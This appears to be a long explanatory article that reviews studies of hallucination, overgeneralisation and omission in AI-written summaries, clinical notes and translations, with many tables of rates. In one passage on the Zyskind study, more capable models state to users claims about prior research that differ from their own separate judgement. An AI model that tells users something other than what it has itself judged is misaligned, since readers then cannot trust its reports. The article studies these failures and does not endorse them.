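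Benign additions do no harm to someone catching up on the news, but a solicitor summarising a police statement should not write "cannabis" if the officer wrote "plants". The model also takes these additions from memory, where it can be wrong, so it is writing that part of the summary freely.

It is hard to say how much this contributes to the high rates on the new set. R1 also added that *Rio* is an animated film, which many readers know. An unsupported claim about a chip's pin settings is less likely to be common knowledge, so I expect a smaller share of the additions in summaries of technical texts to be benign.

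The best models on the new set do not follow a simple pattern either. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, came first, but large models from Mistral and DeepSeek were not far behind, along with IBM's Granite 4. They may all tend to stay close to the wording of the source. Tamber and colleagues point out that a model that only copied parts of the article would avoid hallucinations entirely. The leaderboard does not measure whether a summary is good. On the old set, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, had a lower hallucination rate than Claude Opus 4.1 (3.7% against 4.2%), though few people would choose the Qwen model to summarise anything important.

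### How many errors does the detector miss?

A detector can miss bad summaries and can flag good ones. Suppose that a share *r* of a model's summaries really contain hallucinations, and that the detector catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest. The leaderboard will then show a rate of

*m* = *s r* + *f* (1 − *r*).

HHEM flagged 1.4% of GPT-5's summaries of short texts (*m* = 1.4%). Even if every flag was a mistake, the false-alarm rate *f* on those summaries cannot be much above 1.4%. But this low rate is very weak evidence about *s*, the share of bad summaries that HHEM catches. If HHEM caught only a quarter of the bad summaries and raised no false alarms, the true rate of bad summaries would be 5.6%.

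The human check of the DeepSeek summaries suggests that *s* may be quite low. HHEM's verdicts matched the readers' on 88% of R1's summaries and 70% of V3's. HHEM had flagged exactly one summary in each pair, so it must have missed at least 12 of the 19 V3 summaries in which the readers found something unsupported. These articles were probably harder than average, since R1 had made errors on most of them.

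For a larger check, Bao and colleagues built a benchmark, FaithBench, from passages and summaries on the old leaderboard. They chose cases on which five popular detectors disagreed, because they saw little point in having people label errors that software finds reliably. The first version had 66 passages, each with summaries by ten models. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked every suspect phrase as benign, questionable or unwanted. "Unwanted" covers contradictions of the passage and additions that neither the passage nor real-world facts support. "Questionable" means that reasonable people could disagree about whether the phrase is a hallucination.

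GPT-4o did best, with unwanted hallucinations in 39% of its summaries. Command-R did worst, with 74%. When benign and questionable cases are also counted, the figures are 66% and 93%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rank changed most, from fourth of the ten models to joint seventh, because the only additions in 21% of its summaries were benign.

These rates are far too high to apply to ordinary summaries, since Bao and colleagues chose difficult passages, including some written specifically to trick a model, for example by mixing facts about two people in the same profession. However, 39% of GPT-4o's 66 summaries is about 25, while HHEM flagged 1.5% of GPT-4o's summaries on the whole old set of 1,000 documents, or at most 15. The annotators thus found more bad GPT-4o summaries in a small part of the set than the detector flagged in all of it. Even if GPT-4o had made no mistakes anywhere else, its true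 rate would have been around 2.5%.

The human labels are also imperfect. One annotator's objection was enough to count a summary as unwanted, which pushes the rates up. Working independently, the annotators agreed no better than chance in some batches. Their agreement rose a great deal after they discussed their differences, but they still often disagreed about the benign and questionable cases. If specialists with a highlighting tool miss errors that their colleagues catch in passages of a few hundred words, an ordinary reader will probably miss many more.

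The detectors did little better than chance on FaithBench. Bao and colleagues scored them by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad summaries that a detector catches and the share of good ones that it passes. Random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 Turbo did best, at 58%, and the commercial version of HHEM reached 56%. The low scores are partly by design, because the benchmark consists of cases on which detectors disagree, and several of the detectors tested were used to select those cases.

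Detectors do better on less selective material, but the results are still not impressive. Tamber and colleagues tested them on RAGTruth, a collection of responses by older models in which people have marked the hallucinations. GPT-4o with a good prompt had a balanced accuracy of 85% on the summaries. The free version of HHEM had 64%, even though Vectara had used RAGTruth's training portion to build it. The leaderboard uses the commercial version, which is stronger and should do somewhat better.

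If a detector misses errors at about the same rate for every model, its misses matter less for comparing models than for judging how safe summaries are. Bao and colleagues found that the ten models ranked in much the same order on the old leaderboard as they did by human labels. Tamber and colleagues counted every kind of hallucination, including benign ones, and found a weaker match, with 16 of the 45 pairs of models in the opposite order.

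### Giving the judge marked examples

Tamber and colleagues tried to improve on this with a method called FaithJudge. To assess a new summary, they give the judge (OpenAI's o3-mini, with high reasoning effort) the article and other models' summaries of it, in which people have marked the hallucinations. These examples show the mistakes that models tend to make with that article. On FaithBench, leaving aside the benign and questionable cases, FaithJudge's balanced accuracy was 84%, compared with 69% for the best method without examples. It flagged 81% of the summaries with unwanted hallucinations and 13% of the clean ones. It flagged only 40% of the summaries with benign additions.

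The method works only for articles that people have already annotated, so it can rank models but can't check a summary of a user's own document. The choice of judge also still matters a great deal. Out of the same 511 responses by o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29, o3-mini itself flagged 64 and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 94. Depending on the judge, then, the hallucination rate was 6%, 13% or 18%. (All three judges agreed that Llama 4 Maverick did worse than the other two, so their rankings were more stable than their rates.)

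Tamber and colleagues used FaithJudge to compare three tasks: summarising articles, answering questions from supplied passages, and writing overviews of businesses from structured data, such as a restaurant's entry on the review site Yelp. The table gives the share of responses with hallucinations for seven of the 12 models they list, alongside each model's rate on the old leaderboard. All the figures date from 2025.

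| Model | Old leaderboard (%) | RAGTruth summaries (%) | FaithBench summaries (%) | Answers from passages (%) | Overviews from data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1 | 9.3 | 25.0 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7 | 6.7 | 29.2 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 1.2 | 10.0 | 37.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| o3-mini (high) | 0.8 | 8.0 | 34.7 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 10.0 | 40.3 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
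| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 14.7 | 38.9 | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4 | 12.7 | 44.4 | 12.2 | 51.3 |

For summaries alone, GPT-4o's hallucination rate ranges from 1.5% to 40%, depending on the articles and the judge. The 1.5% figure is too low because HHEM misses errors. The FaithBench and RAGTruth figures overstate the rate in everyday use. FaithBench has only difficult passages, and Tamber and colleagues removed from RAGTruth every source on which all six of the original models had avoided hallucination. They also counted invalid responses, such as a failure to summarise the article, as hallucinations. A good model of that period probably hallucinated in a few per cent of its summaries of short, ordinary news stories. The rate was higher for long or technical documents, and I would not be surprised by 10% or more.

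Across all 12 models, the average rate was 6% for answers, 10% for the RAGTruth summaries and 19% for the overviews. The real gap between answers and overviews may be wider, because removing the sources that had caused no problems raises the rate most for tasks where problems are rare, and answering questions seems to be one of them.

GPT-4o got something wrong in a fifth of the overviews, four times as often as when it answered a question from a passage, even though it was given all the facts it needed, already labelled. This counts against the belief that supplied text keeps a model accurate. One plausible reason for the difference is that an answer is complete once it gives the fact, while an overview of a restaurant is supposed to read like a description of a place, and a list of opening hours and parking options doesn't supply enough material for that.

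## What do summaries distort or leave out even when each sentence looks supported?

Vectara's leaderboard and similar tests count summaries that contain something the source does not support. A summary can pass such a test and still mislead its reader. Take this made-up report of a trial:

> In a 12-week trial, 80 adults with mild insomnia took either a herbal supplement or a placebo. Those on the supplement fell asleep nine minutes sooner on average. Five of them stopped taking it because of palpitations.

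A model might condense it to this:

> A herbal supplement helps people with insomnia fall asleep sooner.

Someone looking for invented facts would probably accept this summary, because every part of it has a counterpart in the report. But the report describes 80 adults with mild insomnia over 12 weeks, while the summary makes a claim about people with insomnia in general. Strictly speaking, that claim is unsupported because the trial does not imply it, but markers and detectors easily miss errors of this kind.

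A more careful model might write:

> In a 12-week trial, adults with mild insomnia who took a herbal supplement fell asleep nine minutes sooner on average than those on a placebo.

The report supports every word of this version, so checking it statement by statement would find no errors. But this version omits the palpitations, which a reader with a heart condition would want to know about.

Counting contradictions doesn't catch these problems either. *SciZoom* (2026), a benchmark for summarising scientific papers at several lengths, reports a contradiction rate of under 0.4% for every model tested. That is somewhat reassuring, but neither summary of the insomnia trial contradicts the report, so this measure would miss any distortion or omission in them.

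### Conclusions that get broader

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often models broaden the conclusions of scientific papers. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 covered 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 covered full-length clinical articles.

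They classed a text's conclusion as "generalised" if it stated the results in at least one of three ways. One is a generic, a claim about a whole category that gives no quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective". Another is the present tense, because "the drug reduces pain", unlike "the drug reduced pain", makes a claim about more than the patients in the trial. The last is a recommendation, such as telling doctors to prescribe the drug. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it had a generalised conclusion and the original did not.

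For example, according to one abstract, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group and left out the dose, the period and the comparison with a placebo.

The table shows the share of summaries with generalised conclusions for the 100 medical abstracts. Of the abstracts themselves, 20% had one.

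| Model | Simple request (%) | Told to avoid inaccuracies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely for every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and roughly doubled their odds across all the abstract summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies may work like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. They tried only one wording of the request, and the effect was far larger for DeepSeek than for the other models.

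Newer models mostly did worse than older ones. The Llama comparison is the most reliable because both versions ran at the same temperature (a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words), and the share rose from 51% to 89%. Several of the other new models ran through their chat websites, where the temperature is unknown. That could have affected their results, since setting the temperature to zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised twice as often as the medical abstracts did, and each Claude version in the table generalised more often than the one before.

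The study also compared the models' summaries of full-length articles with those that experts write for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles, but those by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were. The odds that these models' summaries contained a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times the odds for the experts' summaries. The difference in probability is smaller than this odds ratio suggests. If a quarter of the experts' summaries had generalised conclusions, for instance, about 62% of the models' would, which is two and a half times as many rather than the "nearly five times more likely" that people often repeat.

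### Is a change of tense an error?

Peters and Chin-Yee's headline measure of overgeneralisation is stricter than it sounds, because in practice it comes close to measuring whether a summary reports results in the present tense. In their breakdown by type, which covers the older models, GPT-4 Turbo, given the simple request, overgeneralised 41 of the 200 abstracts and changed past tense to present in 41. The two counts match for every older model and every prompt, probably because generics are in the present tense by definition, so a summary can hardly gain one without also gaining a present-tense claim.

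Some of the examples are mild enough that few readers would object. One abstract said that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat than avoiding caffeine, and ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" such heartbeats. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the original had made the broader claims, not whether the evidence justified them.

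Still, the effect goes beyond grammar. GPT-4 Turbo turned a limited claim into a generic in 51 summaries and changed the tense in fewer. Some of those 51 abstracts already had a generalised conclusion, so in those cases the change did not count towards the total. The wording may also matter more to ordinary readers than to scientists. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople, scientists and two leading language models interpret generics differently, and warns that scientists who use them may lead their audience to overgeneralise.

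One proposed remedy is for developers to make models summarise results in the past tense. This would improve the scores, but "dulaglutide was a safe and effective treatment" would still claim more than the abstract did.

### Newer systems

Nobody seems to have repeated this test on the models of 2026. The closest tests are of systems that draw on many sources at once, which is harder than summarising one text.

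Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, examined research reports written by seven systems using web search or their own retrieval tools. They define "smoothing" as stating a conclusion that has some support in the cited documents but is firmer or broader than the documents as a whole justify. Their software picks out a report's main conclusions and searches the cited documents twice for each, once for supporting evidence and once for limits and counter-evidence. An automatic judge scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, and they treat scores of 3 or more as materially misleading.

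On one set of 65 research questions, 27% of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The true rates may be much lower, because a person who independently scored a sample of claims gave 3 or more to only 62% of those the judge had flagged.

Part of the explanation is that Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited and GPT-5.6 Luna 19%, so both relied mostly on search snippets. Singha Roy and Durrett's team therefore reran both models with the full text of the cited documents in the prompt and web search turned off, which tests fairly directly whether supplying the text helps.

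| Share of conclusions scoring 3 or more | GPT-5.6 Luna (%) | Claude Sonnet 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29 | 61 |
| Web search, with instructions on matching claims to evidence | 26 | 44 |
| Full documents | 23 | 51 |
| Full documents, with the same instructions | 12 | 25 |

Supplying the documents helped only modestly until the models were also told to match their claims to the evidence. In the earlier study, asking for accuracy backfired. These instructions may have worked better because they were more specific or because the models were newer.

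Models may also overstate what a paper found even when they can read it correctly. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models whether research questions had already been studied. Forty of the questions came from newly accepted conference papers and were therefore still open when those papers were submitted. For these questions, the models made 43 claims that an earlier paper had answered the question or come close to it, and 34 of the claims were wrong. When the models checked the same papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims, so misreading the papers can't explain most of the overstatement.

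Zyskind also gave 22 models identical papers. The more capable models were better at judging whether a question was open, but they also had a larger gap between what they judged and what they plainly told the user. This is a second sign, from current models, that greater capability does not automatically prevent overstatement, although overstating how much earlier work has covered is not the same as overstating a drug trial's results.

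### What gets left out

To find an omission, someone has to read the source and decide what the summary should have kept. The best evidence comes from medicine, where doctors can make that decision and judge how much harm an omission could do.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock consultations with a family doctor. They tried 18 set-ups, which differed mostly in their prompts, on 25 consultations each. Two doctors reviewed every sentence of each note and transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which was developing a product to write such notes.

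The doctors found invented or unsupported content in 1.47% of the notes' sentences and omissions in 3.45% of the transcripts' sentences. These percentages make omissions look a little over twice as common, but transcripts are much longer than notes. Dividing the raw counts by the 450 notes gives a better comparison:

| Per note | All | Major |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or unsupported sentences | 0.42 | 0.19 |
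| Omitted sentences | 3.80 | 0.64 |

Omissions were nine times as common as inventions. Asgari and colleagues stress that an individual invention was more likely to be major (44% against 17%), but major omissions still outnumbered major inventions by more than three to one. Nearly a third of the inventions were "negations", in which the note denied something clinically relevant. The averages include some set-ups that the company tried and rejected, so they don't describe a finished product.

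*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024, later published in *JAMA Internal Medicine*) compared GPT-4 Turbo with doctors at writing the narrative part of a discharge summary, which tells a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. The model wrote this part for 100 hospital stays in San Francisco, working from all the clinical notes. Hospital doctors then checked its version and the original doctor's version against the notes, without knowing which was which.

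*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* made the same kind of comparison with two newer models, using ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning. The results were very similar.

| Errors per document | GPT-4 Turbo (discharge) | Doctors (discharge) | GPT-5.1 (ward round) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (ward round) | Doctors (ward round) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
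| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Invented content | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Total | 2.91 | 1.82 | 2.31 | 2.56 | 1.38 |

The models invented no more content than the doctors did, but they left out about twice as much. Counting only invented content would have shown no difference between them.

Williams and colleagues also had the reviewers rate each error's potential for harm from 0 to 7. The average was almost the same for the model's errors (1.35) and the doctors' (1.34), but the model made more errors, and reviewers gave its summaries a higher overall harm score (0.84 against 0.36). Both overall scores are below the level for mild, passing distress or inconvenience. Eleven errors scored 4 or more, meaning they could cause permanent harm. The model made six of them and the doctors made five. Ten of the eleven were omissions.

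Even so, the reviewers rated the two sets of summaries about equally for quality and had no clear preference. They found the model's summaries less comprehensive but more concise and coherent. A discharge summary that reads well but omits a follow-up test may make a better impression than a rambling one that includes it.

A Dutch hospital found much the same in April 2025 with a tool built into its records system. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries and found the model's about as correct as the doctors', more concise but less complete. Both reviewers trusted the doctor's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%.

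### Products in everyday use

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, are probably the most widely studied summarising products. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in which 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, used a scribe for 7,545 notes. The doctors assessed 356 of the drafts for errors and rated each error's severity.

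Of these drafts, 18% contained omissions, 11.5% contained hallucinations, and 9.3% misreported a detail from the visit or attributed it to the wrong person. In one draft, the scribe listed an anxiety drug as the patient's when it was the patient's spouse who was taking it. In 5.3% of drafts, an error could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it, such as an instruction to start taking aspirin that the doctor never gave. Nine hallucinations were this serious, compared with seven omissions, although omissions were more common overall.

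Some of the errors made a claim firmer than its source. For example, one doctor told a patient to continue a medicine under certain conditions, but the scribe wrote "take for one month".

The pilot took place in 2024, so current scribes may do better. The doctors were also volunteers who judged notes of their own visits from memory, usually within a few hours. They would easily spot a drug they never mentioned, but they wouldn't notice that a note left out a remark they had forgotten, so the measured omission rate is more likely too low than too high.

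Surveys of users are harder to interpret. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey about an outpatient trial reported hallucinations. This is a share of people, not of notes, so it depends on how much each person used the tool. If a scribe invented something in 1% of notes, about 45% of clinicians would see this at least once in 60 notes. The interviews are more useful because they show a problem that error counts tend to miss. One doctor said that when a visit covered several things, the tool sometimes "emphasised the more minor problems".

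The best-known failure outside medicine is Apple's. In late 2024, the company's phones began condensing news alerts into about a line. One summary of *New York Times* alerts read "Netanyahu arrested", but the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. Another, under the BBC's name, falsely reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering a health insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps.

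Police forces in the United States have adopted software, such as Axon's Draft One, that drafts reports from body-camera audio. In Heber City, Utah, one such program produced a draft stating that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. The draft was in a sense faithful to its source, since the film was on the recording, but the program did not separate the voices that belonged in a police report from those that didn't.

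Such cases show that these errors reach real users, but not how often. Nobody outside Apple knows how many alerts its phones summarised correctly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One did not keep its original drafts. If so, nobody could later count the officers' corrections. Errors that are absurd or easy to disprove, such as the frog, also get more publicity. A report that leaves out a suspect's request for a lawyer may never attract attention.

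### Would a person have done better?

Comparisons on medical documents suggest that people invent content about as often as models do, so the cause may be the task rather than the model. In Asgari and colleagues' test, clinicians' notes had slightly more unsupported content than the model's notes but fewer omissions.

Equal hallucination counts may still hide a difference between human and model summaries. A doctor who treated the patient can add something true that is missing from the notes, and a reviewer who has only the notes will mark it as a hallucination. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) argues that, for summaries in general, counting all outside material as hallucination is unfair to human writers, because people more often add it on purpose, to give context, while models more often make it up.

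The omissions seem more attributable to the model, but much of the gap may come from how briefly it writes. Reviewers in both discharge studies found the models more concise than the doctors. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* found that longer notes tended to omit less, though one model's longer notes also contained more incorrect content. Instructions can also greatly change how much the same model omits. Using the same model and the same 25 consultations, Asgari's team cut major omissions from 61 to none by rewriting the prompt over several rounds.

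Some omissions also occur because the input lacks the information. An AI scribe that only hears a conversation can't record the label on a medicine box that the patient holds up. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* found that adding video reduced omissions in simulated medication histories. The scribe with video got 2% of 2,160 details wrong.

The human benchmark for overgeneralising is very demanding, because *NEJM Journal Watch* employs experts who write for other experts. A university press office, which wants attention for its research, might do no better than a chatbot. Researchers also overstate things. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate the strength of claims in different parts of papers. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tended to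 make stronger claims than the discussion sections of the same papers. A perfectly faithful summary of such an abstract would repeat the exaggeration.

Models do not always do worse in these comparisons. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who study medical summaries, cites an earlier study of radiology reports and other clinical records in which models' summaries matched those of medical experts in 45% of cases and were better in 36%. A single radiology report gives a model much less to choose from than several days of notes by different doctors. Deciding what the next doctor needs to know from those notes takes judgement, and the doctors who did this left out only about half as much as the models did.

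## How often do translations say something the source does not?

Many of the faults in summaries come from choosing what to keep, whereas a translator is supposed to keep everything. Translations should therefore have fewer omissions and fewer broadened conclusions than summaries. A French version of the insomnia trial, for example, should still mention the 80 adults, the 12 weeks and the palpitations, and anyone who reads both languages can check it sentence by sentence.

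But having to translate everything can also cause errors, because a model can't skip difficult sentences. The target language may also require information that the source text lacks. "I bought this last week" does not reveal the writer's sex, but the Russian past tense has masculine and feminine forms, so the translator usually has to pick one. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this on 1,000 Amazon reviews. Most systems preferred the masculine form when translating into Russian and Serbian. Seven systems for each language showed no overall preference, but their choices still depended on the kind of product.

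### What counts as an error

Suppose a model has to translate this French sentence:

> La librairie fermera pendant six semaines à partir du 3 mars, car le toit fuit.

A correct translation is "The bookshop will close for six weeks from 3 March because the roof is leaking." It can go wrong in several ways:

| Error | English version |
|---|---|
| Mistranslation | The library will close for six weeks from 3 March because the roof is leaking. |
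| Omission | The bookshop will close from 3 March because the roof is leaking. |
| Untranslated text | The librairie will close for six weeks from 3 March because the roof is leaking. |
| Addition | The bookshop will close for six weeks from 3 March because the roof is leaking, and will reopen with a café. |
| Detached translation | Our new novels for spring are now in stock. |

The mistranslation contradicts the source, because *librairie* means a bookshop. The mention of a café is an unsupported statement. Translation researchers often use the word "hallucination" only for output like the last example, which has lost its connection to the source. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) describes an earlier scheme that divides such output into strongly detached, fully detached and "oscillatory" translations, in which the model repeats itself.

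The same work quotes a 2023 study by Guerreiro and colleagues, which covered conventional translation systems and language models in 100 translation directions. They found that language models' hallucinations were "qualitatively different from those of conventional translation models". Most of the language models' hallucinations were translations into the wrong language, surplus text or failed attempts to translate. GPT-4o later failed in similar ways in Filipino. Of the 100 GPT-4o failures that *FilBench* (2025) sorted, 47 were surplus text, 34 were failures to follow instructions and 19 were hallucinations. These counts don't show how often GPT-4o failed, because they cover only its failures.

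Other researchers define hallucination more broadly. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) counts any failure to follow the translation instruction, so a French sentence left untranslated would qualify. A hallucination rate for translations may therefore include errors that a reader would notice at once.

*Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) looks for detached translations with a program that rates how similar the source and translation are in meaning, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent), and flags translations that score too low. This should catch the spring novels example, but it could easily miss the library example, since the rest of that sentence is right.

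Large evaluations with human markers usually count errors of every kind. In error span annotation (ESA), a marker highlights each error in a passage, labels it minor or major, and gives the passage a score from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the marker also records the type of each error, such as mistranslation or grammar. Each error has a weight that depends on its type and severity, and the score is minus the sum of the weights, so a passage with no errors scores zero.

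Both methods count clumsy grammar as well as false statements. ESA doesn't record the type of error, so its results give only a rough upper limit on the number of inventions.

### Models against professional translators

The best-known evaluation is the annual competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). In 2025, human markers judged translations for 16 language pairs, in passages of roughly 100 words. To make the test hard, Kocmi and colleagues used software to pick difficult news articles, social media posts and video clips, then had people mark the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most.

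The error counts in the table are averages over all the translations that people judged for each language, including those by weak systems. The last two columns give the ESA scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, and of a professional translation.

| From English into | Minor errors per passage | Major errors per passage | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 1.0 | 0.2 | 85.8 | 89.2 |
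| Ukrainian | 0.8 | 0.3 | 90.3 | 87.3 |
| Chinese | 1.6 | 0.4 | 83.8 | 82.1 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.3 | 0.4 | 60.6 | 78.5 |
| Russian | 1.8 | 0.9 | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Estonian | 2.7 | 1.1 | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| Maasai | 0.2 | 1.2 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| Icelandic | 3.2 | 1.7 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 1.7 | 2.0 | 94.9 | 92.6 |

At these rates, a thousand-word article would have about two major errors in Japanese and more than fifteen in Icelandic. The best systems presumably make far fewer.

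Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the professional translation in 10 of the 15 language pairs that had one. The professionals did better when translating from English into Japanese, Estonian, Icelandic and Egyptian Arabic, and from Japanese into Chinese. When Kocmi and colleagues ranked all the systems together, the professional translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs. These translations did not get the extra editing that a sworn translation or a published novel would, so the models matched ordinary paid translation rather than the best human work.

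The markers were not very reliable either. A researcher with translation experience noticed oddities in the Serbian results and marked 40 of the documents again. The original markers had missed words that do not exist in Serbian and had marked correct passages as wrong. The table shows the share of words within marked errors.

| Translation into Serbian | Original marking (%) | Second marking (%) |
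|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Professional | 19.2 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| Claude 4 | 9.1 | 15.2 |

Gemini still did better than the professional, but by a much smaller margin. The second marking covered nine sets of translations and found only 15 error-free passages, seven translated by Gemini and three by the professional.

A low score doesn't always mean that a translation is false. Shy-hunyuan-MT, whose developers had used automatic scores to train it, ranked first for Egyptian Arabic by automatic scoring, but human markers gave it 3.2 out of 100. Much of that low score is probably because systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect.

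Speech was the hardest type of material. The best system for Estonian scored 71 on it, compared with 97 on fiction. Systems received automatic transcripts of YouTube clips along with the recordings, while the markers watched the videos, so the markers would have counted an error even if a system had faithfully translated a faulty transcript. The fiction was a single amateur story that had not gone through the selection for difficulty.

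The fiction passages were longer on average than the news passages (117 words against 95), yet the best systems scored higher on the fiction in 11 of 12 languages. Length doesn't seem to be a major problem for passages this short, although a longer document still has more places where errors can occur.

The 2026 WMT competition is less useful for comparing models with professionals. Its organisers planned to use machine translations corrected by people or selected by software as the reference translations (WMT, 2026). The announcement *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) also said that the language model tests would focus on open-weight models, which leaves out many of the strongest.

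### Languages the model barely knows

Alansari and Luqman single out languages with little training data as a particular risk in translation. Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, is an extreme case. Kocmi and colleagues call the translations into Maasai largely unusable, and systems often wrote Swahili instead, a language from a different family. The count of errors per passage is misleadingly low, probably because markers highlighted whole passages as single major errors. The exact scores are also not very meaningful, since even the professional translation scored below 10 and the markers agreed very little.

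Scarce training data does not always produce bad translations, though. Gemini scored 94.9 in Bhojpuri, which Kocmi and colleagues put in the same lowest-resource category as Maasai. Bhojpuri is closely related to Hindi and uses the same script, which may have helped.

The direction of translation also affects how easily readers notice errors. A model translating from English into Maasai can understand the original but can't write Maasai properly, and a Maasai speaker will see that something is wrong. When it translates from Maasai into English, it may not understand the original, but it still writes fluent English, so the reader sees no sign of a mistake.

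*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) found many English translations from Dinka (spoken in South Sudan) and Kanuri (spoken around Lake Chad) that said something the source did not. In many cases, the output for an entire set of medical conversations was hallucinated. Some translations were random, some stayed on topic but had nothing to do with the source sentence, and others translated the sentence and then added to it. Many had religious themes, perhaps because scripture makes up much of the available text in these languages. Some contained racist content or misinformation. The analysis was preliminary and started with the worst-performing systems, so it does not give an overall rate.

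In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025), people checked five models' translations between Bangla and Sylheti, a closely related language of Bangladesh and north-eastern India, using 200 sentences in each direction. They typically found hallucinated or inconsistent content in 15% to 17% of translations. Adding guidance on the dialect to the prompt reduced this to between 12.6% and 13.8%. "Inconsistent" presumably covers ordinary mistranslations too, so the share with invented content was probably lower. Still, even with the best prompt, about one sentence in seven had a problem with its meaning, which is a poor result for single sentences.

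### Sentences with a trap in them

In major languages, the remaining errors are harder to find with standard tests. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *HardMTBench* that 22 systems scored within eight points of one another on a standard Chinese–English test. Scores this close hide differences between systems in fields like finance, healthcare and law, where a wrong term can change the obligations a document creates.

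For *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) asked people to submit material that leading models fail to translate correctly. A submission qualified only if at least eight of ten systems failed it and the contributor's own translation passed. A second person who knew the languages then checked that the test was fair. The first release has 3,456 examples in 109 languages, mostly short texts averaging 19 words.

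One example is the Czech translation of "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google Translate all used *sestra*, the usual Czech word for a nurse, which is feminine. The English sentence clearly implies that the nurses are men, so these translations contradict the source by making them women.

Each example comes with rules that describe the likely mistakes, such as a rule against using *sestra* here, and a model checks each translation against them. The shares of translations that passed all their rules, on a selection of 911 texts, varied somewhat with the model doing the checking:

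| Translator | Passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37–44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28–36 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15–23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5–9 |
| Google Translate | 1–4 |

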